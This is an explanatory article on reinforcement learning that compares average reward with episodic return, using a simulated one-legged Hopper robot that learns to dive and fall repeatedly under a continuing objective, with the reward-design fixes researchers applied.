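# When average reward and episodic return disagree in reinforcement learning

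## Two ways to score the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. We can score its behaviour by average reward, which is the reward it receives per time step over a run that never ends, or by episodic return, which is the total reward it receives in a single attempt from start to finish. The two scores can rank two behaviours differently, and then a program that learned under one score may do badly on the other. The clearest example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to dive forward and fall, over and over, instead of hopping.

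The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Time moves in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a state (for a robot, mostly the angles and speeds of its joints), chooses an action (how hard to drive each motor) and receives a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

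The formal version of this picture is the Markov decision process. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

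### Three ways to add up rewards

An episodic task splits the agent's experience into separate attempts, or episodes, and rewards after the end of an attempt do not count. Write $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step of the attempt. The episodic return is the plain sum

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t .$$

A policy's score is the expected value of this sum over the starting state and any other randomness. The length $T$ can vary between attempts and may depend on what the agent does.

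A continuing task is one unbroken stream of experience in which every later reward counts. The total would usually be infinite, so the natural score is the average reward, or reward rate. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}[R_t],$$

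where the agent follows $\pi$ throughout and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value.

Discounted return keeps the total finite by a different route. It multiplies each later reward by one more factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1:

$$G_\gamma = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{k+1} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004% as much. A reward of 1 on every step for ever gives a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

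Suppose a robot collects a reward of 2 on each of 50 steps, falls, goes back to its starting pose, and repeats this forever. Its episodic return is 100 and its average reward is 2. Its discounted return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 79 if the sum stops at the fall, and 200 if the sum continues through all later attempts.

Most current algorithms train on discounted return, but researchers usually report the undiscounted return per episode. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, describe this mismatch in the two most common families of benchmark, simulated robots and Atari games. Castro calls the reported figure "a different objective" from the one most agents optimise, and asks authors to state the discount factors they used in training and evaluation.

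The reasons for discounting are partly practical. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, makes the general observation that neural networks learn much more stably with a lower $\gamma$ than with $\gamma = 1$, even when the task has no discounting. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry. Without discounting, if the only reward comes at a goal, the sum is the same whether the agent arrives early or late.

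Zhang and Ross cite the classical result that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted return approaches the average reward, and a policy that is optimal for a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 is also optimal for average reward. In theory, then, one could train with $\gamma$ very close to 1 and ignore the difference between the two, but Zhang and Ross add that the leading algorithms tend to break down when $\gamma$ gets too near 1.

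That result is about continuing tasks, though. If the sum stops when the robot falls, raising $\gamma$ towards 1 leads to the episodic return instead. So the discount factor does not settle which of the two undiscounted scores the training approximates. That depends on whether rewards after a fall count. (The phrase "objective mismatch" also names a different problem, not meant here, which Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, identified: a learned model of the environment may predict the next step better without being any more useful for control.)

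### Falling, running out of time and starting again

In the standard Hopper task, an attempt ends when the one-legged robot falls, its torso tilts too far, or 1,000 steps have passed. In every case, the simulator immediately stands the robot up again at the origin. "The end of the episode" therefore combines three separate events that are easy to treat as one.

Termination is an end that follows from the state the agent has reached, such as a fall. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe how the open-source library of that name handles it. No reward can come after a termination, so a learning algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero. ("Value" here means the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards.)

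A time limit cuts the attempt off after a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent is doing. The robot could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last state's value instead of zero. OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate time limits from true endings.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash can happen. If the finish is only a cut-off, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slightly slower on the last lap.

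The right treatment depends on what the designer wants. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tried both on Hopper in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). When they treated the time limit as part of the task, they gave the agent the remaining time as an extra input. In 300-step episodes, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself ahead at the last moment, in what they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When they treated the limit as an interruption, they used the estimated value of the last state to stand in for the rewards after the cutoff. That agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time.

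So the way time limits are handled can decide whether the robot stays upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of such tasks affects learning, reports significant improvements from treating time limits as interruptions, particularly for robots that often reach the limit. It also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

A reset puts the robot back in a starting pose. It normally comes straight after an ending, but Farrahi and Mahmood stress that the two are independent. A task can reset the robot several times within one episode, or reset it in a continuing task, which has no episodes. They also note that a simulated reset is instantaneous, whereas a real robot needs time to get back into position, during which the agent can do nothing.

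### From separate attempts to one unbroken stream

An episodic task is easy to convert into a continuing one once resets are treated separately from terminations. Farrahi and Mahmood do this for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that learns from stored records of single steps. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the episodic version, the record of a fall ends in a terminal state, and the algorithm counts no reward after it. In the continuing version, they ignore the termination signal and replace the terminal state with the first state after the reset, so in the data the agent falls on one step and is standing upright on the next.

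They create no such record when a time limit triggers the reset, because running out of time is not an event in the task. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, remove the time limit and keep only the resets triggered by the robot's state.

The physics is the same as before, but a fall now affects the score differently. In the episodic task the agent loses all the reward it could have earned after the fall, while in the continuing task it moves to a fresh start, which may be a good place to be. If the designer wants falls to lower the score, the reward has to include a penalty for each reset. Wan and colleagues subtract 10 per reset in their robot tasks.

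Neither description is correct for every task. Wan and colleagues consider the episodic form suitable where nothing after the reset matters, as in a video game, and the continuing form suitable where nobody can reset the environment, as in inventory management or investing. Walking robots fall in between, because someone can stand a fallen robot up again and the reward it earns afterwards may well matter. Zhang and Ross class robot locomotion as a continuing task, although the usual benchmark versions are episodic. The Hopper benchmark needs resets in either form because its robot cannot get up after falling.

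### The simulated robots

Most of the evidence on the two scores comes from a handful of robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot. Walker2d adds a second leg. Ant has four legs, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional body with arms and legs. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a two-dimensional pool. The goal for each robot is to move forward as fast as it can.

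Their rewards have up to three main terms:

$$R = w_v \, v + b - w_a \lVert a \rVert^2 .$$

Here $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $b$ is the survival bonus (a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen), and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands, so larger commands reduce the reward more. The weights $w_v$ and $w_a$ differ between robots. Ant and Humanoid also lose a little reward for strong contact forces. The table gives the default settings from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer* documentation. The fifth column follows from $w_a$ and the largest commands each robot accepts.

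| Robot | What terminates an attempt | Survival bonus per step | Weight on speed | Largest action cost per step | Simulated time in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso height below 0.7 m, or tilt beyond 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 8 s |
| Walker2d | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 radian (about 57 degrees) | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 8 s |
| Ant | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50 s |
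| Humanoid | Torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 5 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 15 s |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | None | 1 | 0.6 | 50 s |
| Swimmer | Nothing | None | 1 | 0.0002 | 40 s |

All six have a default time limit of 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, nothing else ends an attempt, so every attempt is the same length however badly the robot moves. Wan and colleagues had to add a reset to their continuing version of HalfCheetah for when the robot flips over.

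The balance between the terms varies a good deal across tasks. On Hopper the action penalty is close to zero, so the reward is roughly speed plus one. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper, or 3.8 per step over a full attempt, with 1 for staying up and about 2.8 for speed. On Ant, the penalty for violent movement can be four times the survival bonus. Humanoid gets most of its reward for not falling unless it runs faster than 4 metres per second, the point at which its reward for speed equals its survival bonus.

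## Why the two scores can rank behaviours in opposite orders

A robot that falls early loses the reward it would have earned by staying up, but it also starts its next attempt sooner. Only average reward accounts for the earlier start. Most of the disagreement between the two scores follows algebraically from a short formula that connects them.

### Return divided by length

Let a fixed policy $\pi$ make $n$ attempts in a row, with a restart after each one. Attempt $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and has return $G_i$. The reward per step over the whole run is

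$$\frac{G_1 + \dots + G_n}{T_1 + \dots + T_n} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i T_i} .$$

As $n$ grows, the law of large numbers takes the top of the right-hand fraction to the expected return, $J(\pi)$, and the bottom to the expected episode length, $L(\pi)$. So

$$r(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi)}{L(\pi)} .$$

Probability theorists call this the renewal-reward theorem. It holds for many processes that repeat in cycles, each with a gain or cost, such as replacing a machine whenever it breaks.

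*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) treats a series of episodes as one endless Markov decision process, in which a restart is an ordinary transition, and proves that every policy then has exactly one stationary distribution over states. Every policy in an episodic task that restarts therefore has a well-defined average reward as well as an episodic return. Researchers had usually assumed such a distribution in continuing tasks and considered it irrelevant in episodic ones.

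Huang's proof gives another way to read the formula. Average reward equals the share of steps that end an attempt, multiplied by the expected return of the next attempt. The share is $1/L(\pi)$ because one step in every $L(\pi)$ ends an attempt.

The formula divides the mean return by the mean length, which is not the same as averaging each attempt's own reward rate. Suppose half of a robot's attempts last 50 steps and earn 4 per step, and the other half last 950 steps and earn 2 per step. The mean of the two rates is 3. But the mean return is 1,050 and the mean length is 500, so the average reward is 2.1. It is close to 2 because the robot spends 95% of its time in the long attempts.

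### When the formula holds

Huang's result needs two conditions. First, the starting state of each attempt must follow the same distribution, whatever state ended the last attempt and whatever the agent did there. Without resets this usually fails, because each attempt then starts where the previous one stopped, as Farrahi and Mahmood point out. Second, the policy must stay fixed. While an agent is still learning, its hundredth attempt has a different distribution from its first, so the formula doesn't describe a training run.

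The other condition is that every policy has a finite expected episode length, which a time limit guarantees. Huang gives the example of a pole-balancing task with no time limit, which can fail this condition because a good policy may keep the pole up forever. That policy's episodic return is then infinite if each step gives a positive reward, but its average reward still exists and equals the reward per step of the unbroken run.

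General statements of the theorem add a condition on the rewards. *Lecture 13*, a set of course notes on renewal processes, requires the reward in a cycle to have a finite mean absolute value, which is enough when the reward arrives in one lump at the end of the cycle. *Renewal processes with costs and rewards*, a review of the theory, gives a counterexample showing that the standard conditions are not enough when rewards build up during the cycle, as they do in reinforcement learning. The run may end partway through a cycle, and the unfinished cycle could contain a huge partial sum that later rewards would have cancelled. Huang avoids this by assuming that the reward on each step is bounded. An unfinished cycle can then contribute no more than its length times a constant, and its effect on the average vanishes in a long run.

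The formula applies even if the robot's behaviour changes over time. In Huang's simulations of HalfCheetah, where every attempt has the same length, the distribution of states kept cycling, but the long-run average still exists because it averages over whole cycles.

### Hopping and diving

In an invented example, a one-legged robot can hop, which earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, or dive, which earns 4 per step for 50 steps and then ends in a fall. Hopping has a return of 3,000 and an average reward of 3, while diving has a return of 200 and an average reward of 4. Hopping's return is therefore 15 times as high as diving's, but its average reward is a quarter lower.

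Episodic return compares behaviours over an equal number of attempts, while average reward compares them over an equal number of steps. Over 1,000 attempts, hopping collects 3 million in reward and diving collects 200,000. Over a million steps, hopping completes 1,000 attempts and again collects 3 million, but diving completes 20,000 attempts and collects 4 million. Episodic return is the right score if attempts are scarce, and average reward is the right score if time is scarce and restarts carry no penalty.

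When both behaviours earn positive rewards, the order reverses whenever

$$1 < \frac{r_{\text{dive}}}{r_{\text{hop}}} < \frac{L_{\text{hop}}}{L_{\text{dive}}} .$$

Here the ratio of lengths is 20, so the two scores would still disagree if diving earned anything from just over 3 to just under 60 per step. A larger ratio widens this range.

Episode length is always positive, so a policy's return and its average reward have the same sign. A policy with a positive return therefore ranks above one with a negative return under both scores. When two policies both have positive returns, their order can reverse only if the one with the higher average reward has shorter episodes. When both have negative returns, the one that loses less per step must have longer episodes, so that it loses more in total.

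Diving's lead in average reward here depends heavily on instantaneous restarts. Some definitions make the restart take time. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) models an episodic task as an endless loop through a reset state, which gives no reward and leads back to the start. If that state adds one step to each attempt, diving averages $200/51$, or about 3.92 per step. With a reset of $d$ steps, diving averages $200/(50+d)$ and hopping $3{,}000/(1{,}000+d)$. Hopping comes out ahead once $d$ reaches 18, which is about a seventh of a second at Hopper's 125 steps per second. A real robot would take far longer to reset, so diving would lose its lead on hardware.

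The reversal also appears in the discounted returns that most algorithms train on. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a sum that stops at the fall, hopping is worth about 300 and diving about 158. If the sum continues through the restarts, hopping is worth 300 and diving 400. Diving can also score higher when the sum stops at the fall, if $\gamma$ is below about 0.973. Rewards after step 50 then count for too little to offset diving's faster start, although hopping's undiscounted return is still 15 times as large.

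### How episode length enters the learning

Many algorithms improve a policy by small changes to its parameters, in the direction that raises the score fastest. That direction is the gradient, written $\nabla$. Since $J = rL$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = L\,\nabla r + r\,\nabla L .$$

Gradient ascent on the average reward follows $\nabla r$ alone. Gradient ascent on the episodic return has an extra term, $r\,\nabla L$, which favours longer attempts when rewards are positive and shorter ones when they are negative. The two methods can therefore move the same policy in different directions long before the agent learns to dive or hop.

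Huang notes that episode length can also change by orders of magnitude during training, increasing in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole, and decreasing in Mountain-Car, where a weak car has to get up a hill. Textbook formulas for the gradient of episodic return often leave out a factor that depends on the average length, treating it as a constant of proportionality. Huang tested this on a version of Hopper, using a million parallel runs to remove nearly all the noise. After 100 updates, the average length had grown sevenfold and the estimate without the factor was clearly off. The estimate with the factor stayed close to the true gradient throughout.

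Leaving out that factor changes the size of each update but not its direction, so it doesn't turn one objective into the other. But in the experiment, episode length varied widely on the type of robot for which the scores disagree.

### A charge on time

Maximising average reward turns out to be the same as maximising episodic return with a fee for every step. Let $r^*$ be the highest average reward that any policy can reach. For every policy, $J(\pi)/L(\pi) \le r^*$. Multiplying by the length, which is positive, gives

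$$J(\pi) - r^* L(\pi) \le 0 ,$$

with equality exactly when $\pi$ reaches $r^*$. So a policy has the best average reward if and only if it maximises $J(\pi) - r^* L(\pi)$, and the maximum is zero.

This is the return minus $r^*$ for each step the attempt lasts. Economists would call the deduction an opportunity cost, because a step spent in this attempt is not spent on the behaviour with the highest average reward. In the example, $r^* = 4$, so diving scores $200 - 200 = 0$. Hopping earns 3 per step but has 4 deducted, so over 1,000 steps it scores $3{,}000 - 4{,}000 = -1{,}000$.

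Under average reward, staying upright is worth only what it earns above the best average rate. Suppose a robot is about to fall but could save itself and hop for another 100 steps, earning 3 per step when the best rate is 4. The rescue adds 300 to the episodic return, but under average reward it is worth $100 \times (3 - 4) = -100$, so the robot does better to fall and start again.

Replacing $r^*$ with an adjustable charge $\lambda$ gives a whole family of scores, $J(\pi) - \lambda L(\pi)$, with episodic return at one end.

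| Charge per step | Hopping, after the charge | Diving, after the charge | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (episodic return) | 3,000 | 200 | Hopping |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | Hopping |
| 2.95 | 50 | 52.5 | Diving, just |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | Diving |
| 4 (best average reward) | −1,000 | 0 | Diving |
| 5 | −2,000 | −50 | Diving |

The order switches at a charge of $2{,}800/950$, or about 2.95. The table also suggests a way to find the best average reward without knowing it in advance. It is the charge at which the best score after the charge is exactly zero. If the best score is positive, the charge is too low, and if it is negative, the charge is too high.

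Dynamic programming, the mathematical theory behind reinforcement learning, has long linked average-reward and episodic problems. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 12* connects problems that minimise average cost per step to "stochastic shortest path" problems, in which the agent tries to reach an end state at the lowest total cost. Subtracting the right constant from each step's reward turns an average-reward problem with restarts into an ordinary episodic one.

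A designer who switches to average reward doesn't have to add a penalty for restarting to the reward, because the robot already compares the value of a fresh start with the value of carrying on. The more reward the robot can collect after a restart, the less reason it has to avoid one.

Farrahi and Mahmood's continuing algorithm subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. Each new reward moves the estimate by 0.03% of the difference between the two. This subtraction isn't what makes the robot dive, although it resembles the penalty on time. In an unbroken stream of rewards, subtracting a fixed number from each one lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the episodic version, the same subtraction could change the ranking completely.

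### Adding a constant to every reward

Add a constant $c$ to the reward on every step, including the last. Average reward and episodic return then change as follows:

$$r(\pi) \to r(\pi) + c, \qquad J(\pi) \to J(\pi) + c\,L(\pi) .$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all average rewards by the same amount, so their order can't change. Each return falls by the constant times the episode length, so the order of the returns can change whenever policies differ in episode length. If we subtract 3.5 from every reward in the example, hopping earns −0.5 per step and diving earns 0.5. The returns become −500 and 25, so diving now ranks higher on both scores. The returns switch order when the constant reaches 2.95, the same value as before, because a per-step time penalty is the same as subtracting a constant from every reward.

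The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary under average reward, but it matters in an episodic task because the agent receives zero reward after the episode ends. Positive rewards therefore give the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and negative rewards give it a reason to end the episode sooner.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves around a grid and receives −1 on each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Shifting the reward from −1 to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal for as long as it can.

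If the agent restarts after each arrival, every policy on that grid has an average reward of exactly −1 per step, whether it walks straight to the goal or wanders for ever. Reaching the goal does not improve the average, even though the same rewards favour short paths under episodic return. To fix this, the designer has to add a reward for arriving. With a bonus of $g$ at the goal, the average reward is $-1 + g/L(\pi)$, so shorter paths score higher again.

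Knox and colleagues study programs that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Because the two clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices the same, so no amount of this data can determine the constant. This is harmless when all attempts have the same length, but when lengths vary, the constant may decide whether the trained agent tries to end the attempt or avoids ending it. In episodic grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that the standard method did "catastrophically" badly unless they added a fix. They suspect that this problem is partly why people who learn rewards from preferences so often force all attempts to the same length.

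*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to follow the end of each attempt with an endless series of steps on which nothing happens and the reward is 0. These steps give the learning program a fixed zero to compare with. The paper's method learns how much worse each action is than the best one, so the best action's value should be zero. With the extra steps, the highest learned value came closer to zero at every training set size.

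Padding an attempt with zero rewards after a fall also turns an episodic task into a continuing one. The padding leaves the total reward unchanged, so the episodic ranking stays the same. The average reward, however, can't distinguish between policies whose attempts end, because it is 0 for all of them. With a restart, the agent instead keeps collecting reward after a fall. Anyone who describes a task as "continuing" should therefore state what happens after a fall.

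### What a survival bonus is worth

Hopper's survival bonus of 1 gives the agent a strong reason to stay upright under episodic return, but it has almost no effect under average reward.

To see why, rewrite the bonus as a reward of 1 on every step, fall or no fall, together with a penalty of 1 on the step of the fall. The totals are identical. The constant part raises every policy's average reward by 1 and drops out of the ranking, which leaves a penalty of 1 per fall. For a bonus of size $b$,

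$$\text{average reward from the bonus} = b - b \times (\text{falls per step}) .$$

If the hopping robot never falls within its 1,000 steps, adding a bonus of 1 to the invented example raises hopping's return from 3,000 to 4,000 and diving's from 200 to 249. The gap in return widens from 2,800 to 3,751. The average reward becomes 4 for hopping and 4.98 for diving, so diving's lead shrinks only from 1 to 0.98, and a designer who looked only at the returns would miss that diving still leads.

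Humanoid's bonus of 5 works the same way. In the continuing version it amounts to a penalty of 5 per fall, or 0.1 per step for a robot that falls every 50 steps. If the simulator also gave the bonus on the step of the fall, it would add 5 to every behaviour's average reward and would not change their ranking.

This is why Farrahi and Mahmood could remove the constant term from Hopper's reward when they converted it to a continuing task. They describe the term's effect on average reward as negligible and rely on an explicit penalty for resets instead. The penalty's required size depends on how much faster the fall-prone behaviour accumulates reward.

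### When the rankings must agree

If every policy has the same expected episode length $L$, then the average reward is $r(\pi) = J(\pi)/L$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected episodic return. Dividing every return by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so both scores rank the policies in the same order. Individual episodes can still vary in length.

Rankings can also coincide when lengths differ. If the policy with the highest average reward also has the longest attempts, and its rewards are positive, then it has the highest return too. But this agreement depends on the zero point of the reward. If two policies differ in both average reward and expected length, adding a large enough constant to the reward at every step will make the two scores disagree. The constant must be positive if the policy with the higher average reward has the shorter attempts, and negative if it has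 the longer ones. For two policies with different average rewards, the scores agree under every such shift if and only if the expected lengths are equal.

Every episode in the standard HalfCheetah and Swimmer tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so their average reward with restarts is the return divided by 1,000. In the continuing HalfCheetah of Wan and colleagues, the time between resets depends on the policy because the robot is reset when it flips over.

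In the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks, the standard locomotion tasks run for a fixed time even if the robot falls over. Farrahi and Mahmood ran the episodic and continuing versions of Soft Actor-Critic on a selection of the suite's tasks with the original rewards, and the two performed similarly. In contrast, on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, where a bad posture triggers a reset, they had removed the constant term from the reward and added a penalty for each reset before comparing the two versions.

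The equal-length condition predicts this pattern, but the pattern is a weak test of it. In the episodic algorithm, an attempt counts as finished only if the robot's state triggers a reset. If that never happens, the episodic and continuing versions store the same records and differ only in whether they subtract the running average, so they were bound to behave similarly. A large difference would have pointed to that subtraction or to a bug, not to a fault in the condition.

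The guarantee also depends on the restarts, because a fixed episode length makes the episodic return agree with the average reward of the restarted task, but not with that of an uninterrupted run. Suppose one HalfCheetah policy earns 5 per step for 900 steps, then flips the robot onto its back and earns nothing, while another earns 4 per step indefinitely. With a restart every 1,000 steps, the first policy wins on both scores, with a return of 4,500 against 4,000 and an average of 4.5 against 4. Without any restarts, the robot stays on its back and the first policy's average reward is 0 against the second's 4, although its 1,000-step return is still 4,500.

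## A one-legged robot that learns to dive

The last section used invented rewards for its hopping and diving robots, but Farrahi and Mahmood observed the same behavior when they trained Hopper as a continuing task. The robot learned to dive forward and fall, the simulator stood it up again, and it dived again. In most runs it earned more reward per step than a robot trained with the ordinary episodic version of the same algorithm, but each attempt earned less than the robot would have by standing still.

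The researchers wanted a version of Soft Actor-Critic that needs no episodes, because animals and working robots learn from one long stream of experience. The robot learned to dive when they ran this version on Hopper with its original reward.

### What Soft Actor-Critic learns from a fall

The algorithm trains a policy network, which chooses the robot's actions, and critic networks, which estimate how much discounted reward will follow a given action in a given state. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes the version that Farrahi and Mahmood started from, which alternates between improving these estimates and shifting the policy towards actions with high estimates. The estimates also include a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the robot trying different movements.

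The algorithm uses two critics and takes the lower of their estimates because a single critic tends to overrate actions, as *SACn* (2025) explains. Each critic also has a copy that changes more slowly. The critics learn from the copies' estimates, which makes training more stable.

For each stored step, the algorithm computes a target and moves the critics towards it. The target is normally the step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the standard algorithm, each stored step also has a termination flag, which appears in the pseudocode of *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026). If the flag marks a fall, the target is the reward alone.

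Farrahi and Mahmood ignore the flag and use the first state after the reset as the next state, which makes diving attractive. They store nothing for the action the robot picks during the reset, because that action has no effect.

Suppose a robot earns 3.5 per step once it is in stride but only 2 per step for the first 20 steps after a reset (these numbers are also invented). With a discount factor of 0.99, being in stride is worth about 350 and a fresh start about 323. In the episodic version, a robot that falls loses nearly all of the 350. In the continuing version, it starts again and loses about 27, the discounted reward it misses while getting back up to speed.

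### Subtracting the average reward

The other two changes work together. The running estimate of the average reward from the last section, written $\bar R$, starts at zero and follows the rewards as they come in:

$$\bar R \leftarrow (1 - 0.0003)\,\bar R + 0.0003\,R .$$

It therefore reflects roughly the last 3,300 steps. The algorithm then subtracts $\bar R$ from the reward whenever it updates a critic. The gap between the target and the critic's current estimate becomes the "differential" error,

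$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a) ,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, including the bonus for randomness. The critics learn by making the square of this error small, averaged over 256 stored steps at a time.

| Stored step | Episodic target | Continuing target |
|---|---|---|
| Robot still upright | $r + \gamma V(s')$ | $r - \bar R + \gamma V(s')$ |
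| Robot falls | $r$ | $r - \bar R + \gamma V(s_{\text{start}})$ |

The subtraction comes from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which gives a small example of why it helps. Three states form a loop, and one of the three transitions gives a reward of 3, so the average reward is 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the states have values of about 101, 99 and 100. Nearly all of each value is the same constant, $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and a neural network has to learn that constant accurately before it can pick up the small differences between states. After the subtraction, the values are about 1, −1 and 0.

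The estimate of the average reward need not be exact. Naik and colleagues show that an error of $k$ shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 shifts every value by 10 but leaves the differences between them unchanged. In algorithms like this one, which learn from old records, a plain running average tracks the behaviour that produced the data, which may differ from the policy under evaluation. Wan and colleagues found it less effective than an estimate built from the critics' own errors, but still helpful. When Farrahi and Mahmood varied the step size from 0.0003, performance hardly changed.

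As the last section explained, centring is safe only in a continuing task. The two algorithms in the Hopper comparison therefore differ in whether they use centring, as well as in how they treat falls. Centring does not change the 27 in the example above.

### What happened on Hopper

Farrahi and Mahmood ran both versions for a million steps, a little over two hours of simulated time. They kept the simulator's usual resets for both, including the one after 1,000 steps, so that neither algorithm could get a fresh start more easily than the other.

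They scored each run in two ways. At every reset, they summed the rewards since the previous reset, without discounting, to get that attempt's return. Every 1,000 steps, they also averaged the last 1,000 rewards, however many falls occurred in that time. They plotted each run as its own line.

The continuing version reached a higher average reward than the episodic version in most runs, but its returns stayed below 1,000. A robot that always stood still would get a return of about 1,000 from the survival bonus alone. The robot in these runs scored lower because it moved fast and fell early.

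Average reward is return divided by episode length, so a robot that averages a reward of 4 per step with returns below 1,000 must fall, on average, within 250 steps, or two seconds.

### Why diving pays

Hopper's reward for speed is the distance that the torso moves forward during a step, divided by the length of the step, 0.008 seconds. Summed over an attempt, this comes to 125 for every metre travelled. If $T$ is the number of steps on which the robot is upright and $D$ is the distance in metres,

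$$\text{return} \approx T + 125\,D .$$

The penalty for large motor commands reduces the return by at most 3 over 1,000 steps. Standing still for a full attempt therefore earns as much reward as travelling 8 metres, and the diving robot can't have covered more than about 8 metres before it fell. A robot that reaches Hopper's threshold of 3,800 covers 22.4 metres.

Under average reward, the survival bonus is nearly the same for every behaviour, so behaviours differ mainly in average speed. Farrahi and Mahmood say the robot learns to dive because a dive reaches a higher forward speed than hopping. That is mechanically plausible, since a diving robot, unlike a hopping one, doesn't have to get its foot back under its body for each landing.

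The simulator also leaves two consequences of the dive out of the reward. According to the Farama Foundation, the speed reward compares the robot's position just before and just after an action. The reset to the origin happens outside any action, so it never counts as backward movement, and the robot can collect reward for covering the same few metres repeatedly. An attempt also ends as soon as the torso sinks or tilts past its limit. The robot is therefore reset to standing before its torso reaches the ground, and the reward does not include the loss of speed in a crash.

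The robot starts each attempt almost at rest, so a dive has to be fast enough to make up for the time spent accelerating.

The survival bonus amounts to a penalty of 1 per fall, which is too small to prevent this because the robot earns as much by travelling 8 millimetres. In versions of the Hopper task before the fifth, a bug gave the robot the bonus even on the step when it fell, which removed the penalty. Farrahi and Mahmood describe the bonus as withheld when the robot falls, so their agent did face the penalty.

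The robot dives because the rewards after the dive count, and it gets to earn them from a fresh start. The "photo finish" that Pardo and colleagues saw had the opposite cause, since nothing after the leap counted.

### Making a fall expensive

Farrahi and Mahmood blame the reward function, although one could also blame the choice of objective. They removed the survival bonus and subtracted 500 from the reward on the step of each fall. On every other step, the reward is now speed minus the small penalty for motor commands.

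The repair effectively raises the penalty for a fall from 1 to 500, or from 8 millimetres to 4 metres when measured in distance.

A short calculation shows why 500 was enough to make the observed dives unprofitable. Let a dive have return $G$ and length $L$ under the original reward. With the penalty, its average reward becomes

$$\frac{G - 500}{L} = \frac{G}{L}\left(1 - \frac{500}{G}\right) .$$

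When $G$ is below 1,000, the bracket is below one half. The dive loses more than half of its average reward, while a robot that hops without falling loses nothing. Diving would have to earn more than twice as much per step as hopping to stay ahead. (Dropping the survival bonus lowers both averages by about 1 and doesn't affect the comparison.)

The penalty is also larger than the return the robot loses at termination in the episodic version. With a reward of 3.8 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is 380.

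Farrahi and Mahmood apply the penalty to the last action before the reset, so that the critics associate it with the movement that led to the fall. They warn that the choice of step can affect performance significantly.

The researchers trained the agent with the new reward but scored it with the original one. A fair comparison required this because standing still earns 0 under the new reward and about 1,000 under the old. Under the original reward, the continuing version's returns were as high as the episodic version's.

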